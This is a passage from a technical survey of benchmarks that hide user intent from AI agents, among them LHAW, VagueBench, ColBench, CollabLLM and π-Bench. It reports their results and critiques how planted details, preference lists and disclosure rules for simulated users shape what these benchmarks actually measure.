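Another call to Gemini 3 Flash separates outcome-critical variants from new tasks. It takes the reduced request and the agent's final response from every trial, then checks whether all the trials reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the request, without assuming anything the request doesn't state. If so, the variant is a new task. In the run with deletions on TheAgentCompany, 164 of 233 candidates failed every time, and 18 of them were classified as new tasks. Pu and colleagues describe the method as based on execution rather than linguistic intuition. That is fair for the divergent and benign classes,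 but separating outcome-critical variants from new tasks still depends on a model's reading of the request.

The filter also limits what LHAW can test. If the builder removed only "leave out resellers" from the customer request, an agent would probably produce a complete list with resellers every time. The judge would likely classify this as a new task, and the filter would drop the variant. Yet a real sales manager could easily forget to mention resellers, and an agent would have trouble noticing because nothing in the request points to the omission.

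The classes also depend on which agent is in the trials. "Outcome-critical" is supposed to mean that agents always fail without the missing detail. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 failed on every variant in this class, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them without a user to ask.

### How much questions recover

The effect of removing details is clearest on MCP-Atlas, where each variant comes from a different task. The 100 variants have 162 removed segments between them, which means that 38 lack one segment and 62 lack two. Pu and colleagues count a variant as solved if at least one of three tries succeeds. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when they ran the tests, are as follows:

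| | One segment removed | Two segments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the complete request | 100% | 100% |
| Solved with the incomplete request | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| Loss, in percentage points | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| Regained by asking, in percentage points | 13.2 | 41.9 |
| Share of the loss regained | 33% | 68% |

With questions, Opus solved 73.7% of the variants missing one segment and 80.6% of those missing two. The two groups contain different tasks, so these figures don't show that removing more information makes tasks easier. The one-segment figure also rests on few cases. Opus lost 15 of the 38 tasks when a segment was removed and regained five by asking questions. Pu and colleagues suggest that questions recover more when two segments are missing because the user has more to tell. An agent may also notice two gaps more easily than one.

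The first row is 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three tries. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so a fresh run on the complete requests would likely score somewhat below 100%, and the true losses are likely somewhat smaller than the table shows.

Most of the benefit came from the outcome-critical variants, where asking questions raised Opus's score from 14% to 70%, compared with 73% to 77% on the divergent ones. The benefit also varied between benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, Opus rose from 31.8% to 38.9% with questions, still far below its 61.5% on the complete tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of trials and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%. Pu and colleagues also calculate the gain per question, which penalizes agents that ask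 a lot.

An answer may come too late to be useful. Gulati and colleagues tested this on 84 of the LHAW variants by removing the tool for asking questions and inserting the missing detail at a fixed point in the work. For MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal, agents solved 40% without the detail and 80% with the complete request. They solved 78% if the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% if it arrived at 30%, and 39% if it arrived at 70%. Details about missing inputs stayed useful for longer, perhaps because an agent can find some inputs by exploring. When models could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is too late for most missing goals.

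The constraint variants from MCP-Atlas show why the complete request must always be rerun as a control. Agents solved 12% of them without the constraint and 12% with the complete request. Removing the constraint had no measurable effect, so asking about it could not have helped.

### Which missing details matter most

LHAW's kinds of detail are broad enough to apply to any task. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) uses more specific categories for software issues, derived from annotators' notes on 112 real issues that lacked important information. GPT-5 then marked which of these categories appeared in each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues and wrote three incomplete versions of each, leaving out a random selection of categories. The researchers told it to write like a real developer, so the results should look more natural than the *Ambig-SWE* summaries.

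The researchers ran a single coding agent on 700 of these versions. It solved 43.8% of the issues in their complete form and 23.7% in their incomplete form. They then trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributed to the predictions. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. Scaled to add up to 1, the contributions are:

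| Category | Example of a missing detail | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 0.105 |
| External references | The contents of a linked page | 0.065 |

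It makes sense that error information comes first, since an error message often points to the faulty file. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig treat the order only as an indication.

They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. The evidence is unclear because their table and text disagree. According to the table, error information was missing from 65% of the 112 vague issues and expected behavior from 33%. The text swaps these two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted detail and the most important. The argument would then rest mainly on version information, which was missing from only 3% of the issues but has the third-largest weight.

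A better reason to take the weights seriously is that they improved a model's questions. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions, and rewarded it for asking about categories with high weights and for questions the user could answer. On 250 issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, 36.8% with questions from CLARITI and 41.6% with the complete issue. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the researchers trained CLARITI without the weights, the agent solved 32.0% of the issues, 12 fewer than with them.

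The researchers report that CLARITI reached 88% of the Full score, which is the performance with complete issues. By the same figures, it closed 75% of the gap.

Only about 37% of the questions from either model counted as answerable, meaning that the original issue contained the answer and the incomplete version did not. A sensible question could therefore count as unanswerable because the person who reported the bug never mentioned the answer, even if they would have known it. Every benchmark in this section that gives the agent a user to question has a similar limit, because the planted intent contains little beyond what somebody wrote down for the original task.

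### Details the agent can find by exploring

LHAW gives lower priority to removing details the agent could find in its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests only such details, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In these scenarios, the request sounds complete, but the environment contains evidence of an unstated requirement, and the agent cannot ask questions.

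In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The request omits that the phone's sound is in stereo, with the balance shifted far to the right, so the two people would hear different things. The agent can discover this by reading the audio settings. To pass, it must connect the AirPods, switch to mono, center the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing. The last requirement is easy to miss because switching to mono pauses the podcast.

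The environment is a phone simulated by a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, using a file that specifies the result of every action. The file also contains the pass conditions, but these are hidden from Claude Opus 4.5. Another model compares the agent's actions and the final state of the phone with these conditions.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of the scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the conditions per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% of the scenarios and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found three common causes. Agents acted without first exploring the environment, switched on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

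These scores do not measure how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios until a model failed, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Excluding the scenarios that every model passed makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of phone requests would be.

The answer key also comes from expert judgment, rather than from details removed from a longer request as in *Ambig-SWE* and LHAW. An author judged that users would expect the mono setting, and two other experts had to agree that the expectation was widely shared and that an agent could discover the need for it. This works for requirements that nearly everyone has, such as not deleting files without a backup, but it would not work for one sales manager's wish to leave out resellers unless the company's files recorded it.

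Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let the agent ask questions because many assistants work in the background, where interrupting the user is undesirable. They regard knowing when to ask as a separate skill that a later version could measure. The two skills need separate scores because, in the AirPods scenario, an agent that asked the user about the balance setting would probably get the right result even though it could have looked the setting up.

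## Planting preferences in writing, coding and design tasks

Removing a detail from a request works well when the detail is a fact, such as a file name or a reporting period. It works less well for an essay or a web page, because much of what the user wants is a matter of taste and nobody has written it all down. Suppose the sales manager asks for a one-page report on the top customers. The manager may want short paragraphs, a chart at the top and no jargon, but an experimenter can't delete these preferences from a request that never included them.

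Some experimenters have planted preferences by giving the simulated user a finished piece of work and having it steer the agent towards that target. Others have given the user a list of preferences.

Work on learning hidden preferences goes back at least to PRELUDE, which Ge Gao and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Aligning LLM agents by learning latent preference from user edits*. As the title suggests, the agent learns from a user's changes to its text. If the manager cuts every draft by half, an agent could infer without asking that the manager prefers short reports. Qian and colleagues credit such designs with progress towards adaptive agents, but say they often cover narrow tasks or assume that the user never changes.

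### A finished artifact as the target

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark with programming and web design tasks. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a Python function's name, its inputs and a general description. The simulated user sees a finished version of the function, up to 50 lines long, and answers questions about it in plain language without writing any code. The agent has at most ten rounds of conversation and succeeds only if its function passes all ten hidden tests.

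In the design tasks, the hidden target is a web page of about 100 lines of HTML. The agent submits a draft in each round, and the simulated user compares it with the target and describes the differences. Zhou and colleagues score the last draft by its visual similarity to the target. They use CLIP, a model that converts each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

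| Model | Functions solved without conversation | Functions solved with conversation | Page similarity without conversation | Page similarity with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 22.4% | 63.1 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8% | 35.0% | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| o1-mini | 13.1% | 30.3% | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 40.4% | 68.6 | 78.1 |

Conversation at least doubled every model's success rate on the programming tasks. The models all date from 2024, so the size of the gain matters more than the scores. There was no control run with complete specifications, so some of the remaining failures may reflect weak programming.

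The two kinds of task also test different skills. A programming agent has to work out what to ask, while a design agent can submit a rough page and wait for criticism. The design scores are harder to interpret, because a page built from the description alone already scores above 60 for similarity, and it is unclear how much of a user's taste another ten points represents.

Zhou and colleagues also used the hidden target to train agents. A final pass or fail doesn't show which of an agent's questions helped, so they trained a second model, called a critic, to score each turn. The critic sees the target, but the agent does not. The training has three steps:

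1. The researchers take two recorded conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a better result.
2. They train the critic to give the turns of the better conversation a higher total score. If A is the critic's score for a turn, σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor, the critic learns by minimizing −log σ(β × sum of A over the better conversation − β × sum of A over the worse one).
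3. For each turn, they sample 16 possible replies from the agent. The critic ranks them, and the agent learns to favor replies from the top half over replies from the bottom half.

This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 22.4% to 40.4% on the programming tasks, level with GPT-4o. When the researchers hid the target from the critic, the trained agent reached 31.2%, below the 34.4% from a simpler method with no critic. In this experiment, a critic was much better at picking out useful turns when it knew the planted intent.

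*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses finished articles as targets. GPT-4o-mini plays the simulated user and receives one of 100 articles from the publishing site Medium. Its prompt describes the article as what the user considers satisfactory, and it has to infer the desired length, structure and style from the text. It must start with a vague request, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying the article. The agent's document is scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with the article.

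Wu and colleagues added 600 coding problems and 200 difficult mathematics problems. They score the code with tests and use a language model to check the final answers in mathematics. The simulated user in these tasks has a problem statement rather than preferences, so the tasks resemble those with deleted details.

CollabLLM is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Wu and colleagues trained with this simulated user. They score a possible reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The reward combines the resulting task score with a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. So a clarifying question can earn a high reward if the answer leads to a better document, even though the question produces no finished work by itself.

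| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the version with the prompt. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, with the smallest on the document task, the only one with a planted preference. Wu and colleagues also report a 46.3% improvement in interactivity, as rated by a language model, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded a very similar rating.

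The training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered 72% of the clear questions without asking, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece such as a story, or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which one. They first answered a few questions about their topic to form a rough idea of what they wanted, then exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant. Participants using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared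 with 39% of the original model's users.

This is good evidence that people liked writing with CollabLLM, and better evidence than the small BLEU gain. But the participants had no target article and judged their own documents, so the study does not show that closeness to a hidden article predicts satisfaction. It also tested only writing. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that some of the preferences formed during the conversation.

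### A list of preferences

Giving the simulated user a list of preferences avoids the need to infer them from a finished product. In *UserBench*, the list contains travel preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, and only the simulated user can see it. The simulated user, GPT-4o, never states a preference outright. A traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a tight schedule and wanting to spend little time in transit. Qian and colleagues wrote 902 such hints for 82 preferences.

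The agent can question the user and search a database of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. For each part of the trip, the database contains one best option, three other correct ones, ten that violate a preference and five irrelevant ones. The best option satisfies every preference at the lowest cost and earns 1 point, the other correct ones earn 0.8, and the rest earn 0.

When the agents could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the highest average score (0.33). Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences than any other agent (34%, compared with GPT-4o's 27%) but scored 0.31. Learning what the user wants and choosing accordingly therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

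When Qian and colleagues let agents recommend several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it uncovered fewer of the user's preferences, only 15%. The gain most likely came from lucky guesses, so the single-choice score is more informative.

Preferences can also concern how the agent behaves. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 100 simulated users three preferences about the conversation. One user might want the key points at the end of every reply, and another might want to see several options and their trade-offs before deciding. Each user works through 20 problems in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge, one per session, and the agent must learn the preferences along the way. Only the simulated user sees the preferences and the full problem.

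The simulated user keeps a draft answer that the agent cannot see. It updates the draft only when a reply is both helpful and in line with its preferences. Otherwise, it tells the agent what it prefers. Mehri and colleagues measure the accuracy of the final draft and count how often the user had to correct the way the agent interacted with it.

Mehri and colleagues gave some agents a memory, which the agent updates after each session with what it has learned about the user. With memory, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 46.4%, and the number of corrections fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. Part of the accuracy gain follows from the rule for updating the draft, which gives no credit for a correct explanation in the wrong style. The researchers acknowledge that real people can often learn from such an explanation, and say they chose the rule to isolate the effect of following preferences.

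Agents with memory did about as well as agents that received the list of preferences from the start, and sometimes better. According to Mehri and colleagues, the memory also recorded when each preference applied and what satisfied it. A preference for "concise" replies, for instance, doesn't specify how short a reply must be. The agent therefore also has to learn how the simulated user interprets the list.

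A study with 19 people found a similar benefit. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. But the participants, like the crowd workers with goal cards, were acting out someone else's wishes. They adopted preferences similar to those in the benchmark and made sure the agent followed them, so the study tests the simulated user's behavior more than the realism of its preferences. Mehri and colleagues left coding out of the simulated benchmark because the simulated user did not behave as intended on tasks that complex.

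*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent another source of information, a log of the user's past actions with times and places. The agent operates a simulated Android phone for one of four users: a researcher, a developer, a student or a grandmother. The simulated user, again GPT-4o, has a profile of habits, preferences and constraints that the agent cannot see. When asked to order lunch, the agent can look for earlier orders in the log, ask the user or do both.

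The benchmark has 42 fully specified tasks, 86 that depend on the user's preferences, and 64 in which there is no request and the agent must decide whether to act, ask permission or do nothing. Programs check facts such as whether the agent placed an order with the right app, and a language model judges qualities such as fit with the user's preferences. For tasks that use both, the final score is:

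score = λ × program's score + (1 − λ) × model's score

When more of a task's requirements depend on preferences, Chen and colleagues give more weight to the score the model assigns.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest of the eleven models tested, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks with vague instructions. On the preference tasks, 93.8% of its failures involved poor clarification or satisfying only some of the preferences. On the tasks without a request, 80% of its failures came from acting when it should have held back or doing nothing when it should have acted. Strong models did well on the fully specified tasks, so trouble operating the phone explains few of these failures.

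### Simulated and real users in Collaborative Gym

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) used both simulated and real users in the same three kinds of task. The agent and the user share a workspace, and either can edit the work or send a message at any time. In travel planning, the simulated user's hidden information includes a budget and special requests about accommodation. In data analysis, it is background knowledge about the data. For the third task, writing the related-work section of a research paper, Shao and colleagues extracted three to nine hints from a finished paper, such as its subheadings, citations and style. This combines the two methods, since the hints form a list taken from an artifact.

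The real users were 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work. They took part in 150 sessions and had their own preferences instead of planted ones. The table compares the results of the GPT-4o agent that both groups used with those of a GPT-4o agent that worked alone.

| | Travel planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user: work delivered | 73.5% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
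| Simulated user: score of delivered work | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.434 |
| Agent alone: work delivered | 87.3% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| Agent alone: score of delivered work | 0.591 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| Real user: work delivered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real user: own rating of the work, from 0 to 1 | 0.788 | 0.604 | 0.804 |
| Real user: preferred it to the lone agent's work | 86% | 66% | 74% |

The agent's work scored higher with the simulated user than alone in all three tasks, but these scores leave out work it never delivered. If undelivered work counts as zero, the agent does slightly worse with the simulated user in travel planning (0.49 against 0.52) and data analysis (0.39 against 0.40), but still does better in the related-work task (0.64 against 0.56). Real users made sure every task was finished, so this problem did not arise with them.

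Most of the scores for simulated and real users are not comparable, because programs or models scored the simulated sessions, while the real users rated their own results. The real users also compared work they had helped make with the lone agent's version, which may have biased them toward their own. The exception is the related-work task, for which Shao and colleagues report an automatic score in both conditions. The two scores are almost identical (0.658 and 0.660).

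However, that score is weak evidence of whether an agent met the hidden preferences, because the model that grades the related-work sections is given only the topic and the text, not the hints. It grades general qualities such as varied citations and clear organization, so an agent could ignore every hint and still get full marks. Real users were least satisfied with this task, rating the collaboration 3.06 out of 5, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the users' strong views about how to organize the papers.

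The agent failed in similar ways with simulated and real users. Communication problems were the most common with both, affecting 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones. The agent failed to adapt to the user's preferences in 11% of simulated sessions and 16% of real ones. Problems with the tools and limits of the working environment were about twice as common with real users (28% against 13%), whose sessions used live services such as Google Maps.

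### Features that nobody asked for

Inferring preferences from a finished artifact assumes that its author wanted every feature. Suppose an experimenter uses a sales manager's last report as the target. It ranks customers by revenue, leaves out resellers and has a blue header. The manager cared about the first two, but the blue header came from the company's template. A simulated user that sees only the report can't tell which features the manager cared about, and may ask for a blue header as firmly as it asks to leave out resellers.

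The same could happen with Medium articles and research papers. An article may be long because its author had no time to shorten it, and a paper may have three subsections because of a page limit. The finished text also doesn't show what the author wanted but could not achieve. An agent that writes a clearer opening than the original would probably lose points on BLEU, even if the author would have preferred the new one.

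Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a person with preferences, generated the functions for ColBench's programming tasks from excerpts of web pages and wrote the descriptions and tests. Zhou and colleagues kept only functions that passed their own tests and inspected the test tasks by hand. These checks show that the code and the tests agree, but not that anyone would want a function to return zero for an empty list, for example. Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product, but they consider a clear target a reasonable assumption because it makes the benchmark more reliable.

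Their argument is sound if the aim is to measure how well an agent obtains hidden information. An arbitrary detail works as well for this as one the user cares about, as long as the simulated user answers consistently and the tests check for that detail. The argument is weaker if the aim is to train agents for people. An agent rewarded for matching every feature of a target may learn to ask about header colors, which wastes the time of a manager who would accept any color. Gomm and colleagues raise the same objection about choices left open on purpose, but the problem is harder to fix here because an artifact doesn't show which choices its author was indifferent to.

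The scoring method can reduce the problem. ColBench's hidden tests check only what a function does, so the agent can write the code in any way that produces the right behavior. With CLIP similarity and BLEU, any visible or verbal difference can lower the score. Leaving unimportant features unscored would also help, but the author would have to mark them, which would make using existing work much less convenient.

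A list of preferences lets the experimenter decide explicitly what the simulated user cares about, but the combination may be one that few real people would have. Qian and colleagues combine travel preferences at random, and Mehri and colleagues assign each user a random persona and three random preferences. Random selection doesn't ensure that the preferences fit together, as the features of a single artifact had to.

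## Controlling what the simulated user reveals

A hidden intent tests an agent only if the agent has to find it. If the simulated sales manager opens with "top customers by revenue, last quarter, no resellers", the request is no longer ambiguous. If the manager won't name the period even when asked, the agent can only guess. Benchmark builders try to avoid both problems with a disclosure rule, an instruction that specifies what the simulated user may reveal and when.

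### Limiting what the user can answer

The simplest rules restrict the simulated user to a fixed source. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user replies "I don't have that information" when the original bug report lacks the answer. This discourages the language model from inventing details that would mislead the agent, such as a Python version. However, the simulated user also can't supply information that the person who reported the bug would know but left out of the report.

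Pu and colleagues restrict the simulated user further in LHAW. Their user has the original task and a record of the missing details, but it answers only questions about those details and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. The agent reaches the user through a tool, so the user can't volunteer anything before the first question. Because the user can't help with anything else, the missing details are the likely reason if an agent does better with the tool.

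The drawback is that a substantive answer shows the agent that a detail matters, while "use your best judgment" suggests that it doesn't, or that the request already covers it. An agent could ask about everything and act only on the substantive replies, although it would do poorly on Pu and colleagues' measure of gain per question. In contrast, some real managers, if asked about the header color, would pick one on the spot and then expect to see it.

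### Matching each question to a hidden detail

VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, has more detailed rules. Its 4,930 source queries were selected from more than 100,000 sent to a commercial assistant because they were complete enough to make vague. Language models labelled the goal and the details in each one. An "intent-vague" version hides what the user wants done, and a "fully-vague" version leaves little more than the topic. The test set has 250 queries, each in its complete form and both vague forms.

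In one fully vague example, the agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user wants a recommendation for a restaurant near University Avenue that suits a business meal, costs around $120 per person and ideally has a private room. The simulated user, played by GLM-5.1, has a table that lists each hidden detail with the keywords that trigger it and the reply to give. It responds as follows:

| What the agent asks about | What the simulated user does |
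|---|---|
| The area | Gives the area |
| Roughly how much the user wants to spend | Gives the budget, since the meaning matches even if the keywords don't |
| The area and the occasion in one question | Gives both |
| Whether the user has "any requirements" for the meal | Gives the occasion and keeps the rest back |
| Something not in the table, such as parking | Deflects, for example with "you decide for me" |
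| The area again | Says it has already mentioned this, or repeats the answer, for no further credit |

These rules stop an agent from getting the whole list with one open question, and they let the researchers count how much each question recovered. But a person asked about requirements would probably mention the budget and the private room too. By contrast, the rule for combined questions sets no limit, so an agent could name the area, occasion, budget and seating in one message and learn all four. Many people would answer only part of such a message.

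A deflection can also mislead the agent. One stock reply is that the user has no particular preference, so if GLM-5.1 fails to recognize a match, the user may deny a preference that is part of the planted intent. Scripted replies can also distort the intent. In the restaurant example, a private room is "ideally" wanted in the description, required in the table, and "preferred" in the reply. An agent that treats the room as optional has understood the user correctly but may still fail to meet the table's requirement.

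Most models asked questions too rarely for these rules to matter. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 4% to 11% of the fully vague queries. Two human annotators checked 50 of these queries and thought all of them needed a question. However, the annotators could see the complete version of each query, which makes it easier to notice what is missing.

When a prompt encouraged questions, Qwen3.5 27B asked them on 47% of the fully vague queries, up from 2%, but also on 43% of the complete ones. A training method called DialogGRPO worked better. It maps possible conversations as a network in which each point represents the set of hidden details recovered so far. At each point, it compares several candidate questions and trains the model to favor those that recover more details or lead to better final answers. The trained model asked questions on 91% of the fully vague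 queries and only 5% of the complete ones.

The same kind of simulated user answered the model's questions during training, so the model learned to question someone who follows these rules. The researchers expect their gains to be an upper bound, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to elaborate.

### Letting the user volunteer, at a cost to the agent

Under the rules in VagueBench, an agent that asks nothing learns nothing. *π-Bench* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the user eventually volunteers every hidden requirement but the agent loses credit for needing the help. The benchmark has 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, among them a law trainee and a pharmacist. Each of them works with the agent over 20 sessions in a shared workspace. GPT-5.4 plays the user and goes through two stages after each of the agent's replies:

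1. It checks whether the reply, or a file the agent has produced, already meets any of the hidden requirements. It marks these as "completed" and doesn't raise them again.
2. It checks whether the agent has asked a question aimed at any of the remaining requirements. If so, it answers and marks them as "inferred". If not, it picks one remaining requirement, reveals it and marks it as "provided".

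The session ends once every requirement has a mark and the agent has given its final response. The proactivity score is the share of requirements marked "completed" or "inferred":

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden requirements

A separate checklist measures how much of the finished work is correct.

The first stage prevents the user from asking for something the agent has already done. It also gives credit to an agent that remembers a preference from an earlier session, such as how to name files. The second stage ensures that a missing detail never makes a task impossible. Together, the checklist and proactivity scores distinguish agents that are bad at finding out what the user wants from agents that are bad at doing it. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the checklist items but had a proactivity score of only 43.1%. Seed 2.0 Pro had the reverse problem, meeting 52.1% of the items with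 a proactivity score of 58.4%.

The researchers also removed the earlier sessions that some tasks depended on. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average across three models, but the checklist score fell by only 2.5 because the simulated user supplied most of what the agents could no longer infer.

The simulated user behaves oddly in places. It reveals missing requirements one at a time and never forgets any. It also doesn't count "anything else?" as a targeted question, so when the agent asks this, the user volunteers a requirement because no targeted question has come. The exchange looks like an ordinary question and answer, but the agent gets no credit for it. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks by ending every message with the same phrase.

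The "completed" mark is open to two errors. An agent that meets a requirement by luck gets the same credit as one that worked it out. The prompt also tells GPT-5.4 to trust the agent's wording as long as it is specific, so a detailed claim could pass even if the work is poor. The checklist provides a second chance to catch poor work, but it doesn't detect requirements met by luck.

### Leaving the preference in the agent's records

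A user doesn't have to reveal a preference that the agent can look up. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) scatters the preferences of 56 invented users through records of their past chats, orders, searches and reviews. One user once mentioned being sensitive to caffeine, and drinks strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon. The user now asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to find the old remark, notice that the request omits the meeting time, and ask for it. The user says it is in the afternoon, so the agent should order a low-caffeine coffee.

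The user's answer contains only a fact about the meeting, and the agent still needs the records to use it. A builder can make sure the simulated user doesn't leak the preference by leaving it out of the prompt. But if the agent then asks "strong or weak?", the simulated user has to dodge the question or make something up, whereas a real person would just answer. If the prompt includes the preference, the agent can ask for it instead of using the records, and the task no longer tests whether the agent can use them.

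Tasks with missing information are harder than those in which the agent only has to apply a preference. The Claude models averaged 27.4 points out of 100 on these and 46.0 on the others. Finding the preference is only part of the difficulty, since the Claude models still averaged only 51.2 when the researchers gave them the correct preferences directly.

### Information the agent has to earn

In the designs described so far, the simulated user answers any well-aimed question. That is reasonable for a budget, but people don't reveal painful matters to anyone who asks. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He et al., 2026) builds simulated users for AI companions, chat programs that offer emotional support. Each user has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A level from 0 to 4, which the agent can't see,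 determines how much the user may reveal, though the user never has to reveal anything. It may share only surface facts at levels 0 and 1, feelings as well at levels 2 and 3, and deep vulnerabilities only at level 4.

Each reply from the agent falls into one of eight classes, which change the level as follows:

| The agent's reply | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects or names a feeling | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
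| Has kept this up for at least two exchanges | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| Takes in a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises from 3 to 4 |
| Continues in the same way | Stays the same |
| Offers advice too soon | Stays the same, but the count of good exchanges restarts |
| Is bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Does something this user particularly dislikes | Falls by 1, and the user becomes guarded |
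| Judges or lectures | Falls by 1, and the user becomes guarded |

At level 4, a lecture lowers the level to 3 and makes the user guarded, while a bland reply lowers it to 1 without making the user guarded. Liu and colleagues point out that a bland reply therefore lowers the level more than a judgmental one. This follows from how they wrote the rules, and it seems doubtful as a description of people.

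Liu and colleagues used a program to apply the table while generating training conversations. The finished simulator is a language model that learned the pattern from those conversations and runs without the program. To test whether it had learned the pattern, they had each simulated user talk to a well-behaved agent and to one that did things the user disliked. Each pair of conversations scores +1 if the user reveals more than surface facts only to the well-behaved agent, −1 if only to the other one, and 0 if there is no difference. In English, an untrained model averaged 0.14 and the trained one 0.68.

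A simulated user scores 0 on this test whether it reveals everything or nothing, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often it revealed deep vulnerabilities to the badly behaved agent. The untrained model did so in about a third of conversations, compared with 3% to 8% for simulators that kept to the rules. Builders of other benchmarks could copy this check by running their simulated user once with an agent that asks good questions and once with one that asks none.

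The simulator is the test environment for *CompanionBench* (2026), which ranks companion agents. Liu and colleagues tested how much the ranking of twelve agents depends on the simulated user. When they retrained the simulator without the notes on which level each item on the list requires, no agent's score changed detectably, but at least one agent moved three places in the ranking. When they instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, all twelve scores rose by about half a point, but no agent moved more than two places. A builder who replaces the simulated user should therefore check both the ranking and the scores.

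The evidence on rankings is thin, because Liu and colleagues compare the three places with a single rerun, in which the largest change in rank was one position. The levels also depend on sorting replies into the eight classes, and agreement on the sorting was only moderate (kappa = 0.43). Real conversations partly supported the design. People shared deep matters more often after the agent had earned a higher level, but the levels didn't predict how much people revealed overall.

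### Checking whether the user follows its instructions

Most disclosure rules are sentences in a prompt, and the model simulating the user may ignore them. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how often this happens in tasks from the τ-bench family. The paper uses the term "functional fidelity" for how well a simulated user obeys its written instructions, which this report calls contract fidelity. It is separate from human realism, since a simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

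Each task gives the simulated user a private blueprint with a persona, a goal, specific instructions, and lists of what the user does and doesn't know. The user also gets general guidelines, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. Claude Opus 4.8 turned these documents into 2,141 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 5.7 per task. Each criterion must quote the passage it comes from and concern only the user's behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

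The criteria cover four kinds of failure:

- inventing facts or claiming actions that never happened
- giving information too early
- abandoning or changing the goal
- withholding information or skipping an action when the agent asks for it

An episode, meaning one conversation about one task, passes only if the user meets every criterion that applies:

fidelity = episodes in which every criterion passes / all episodes

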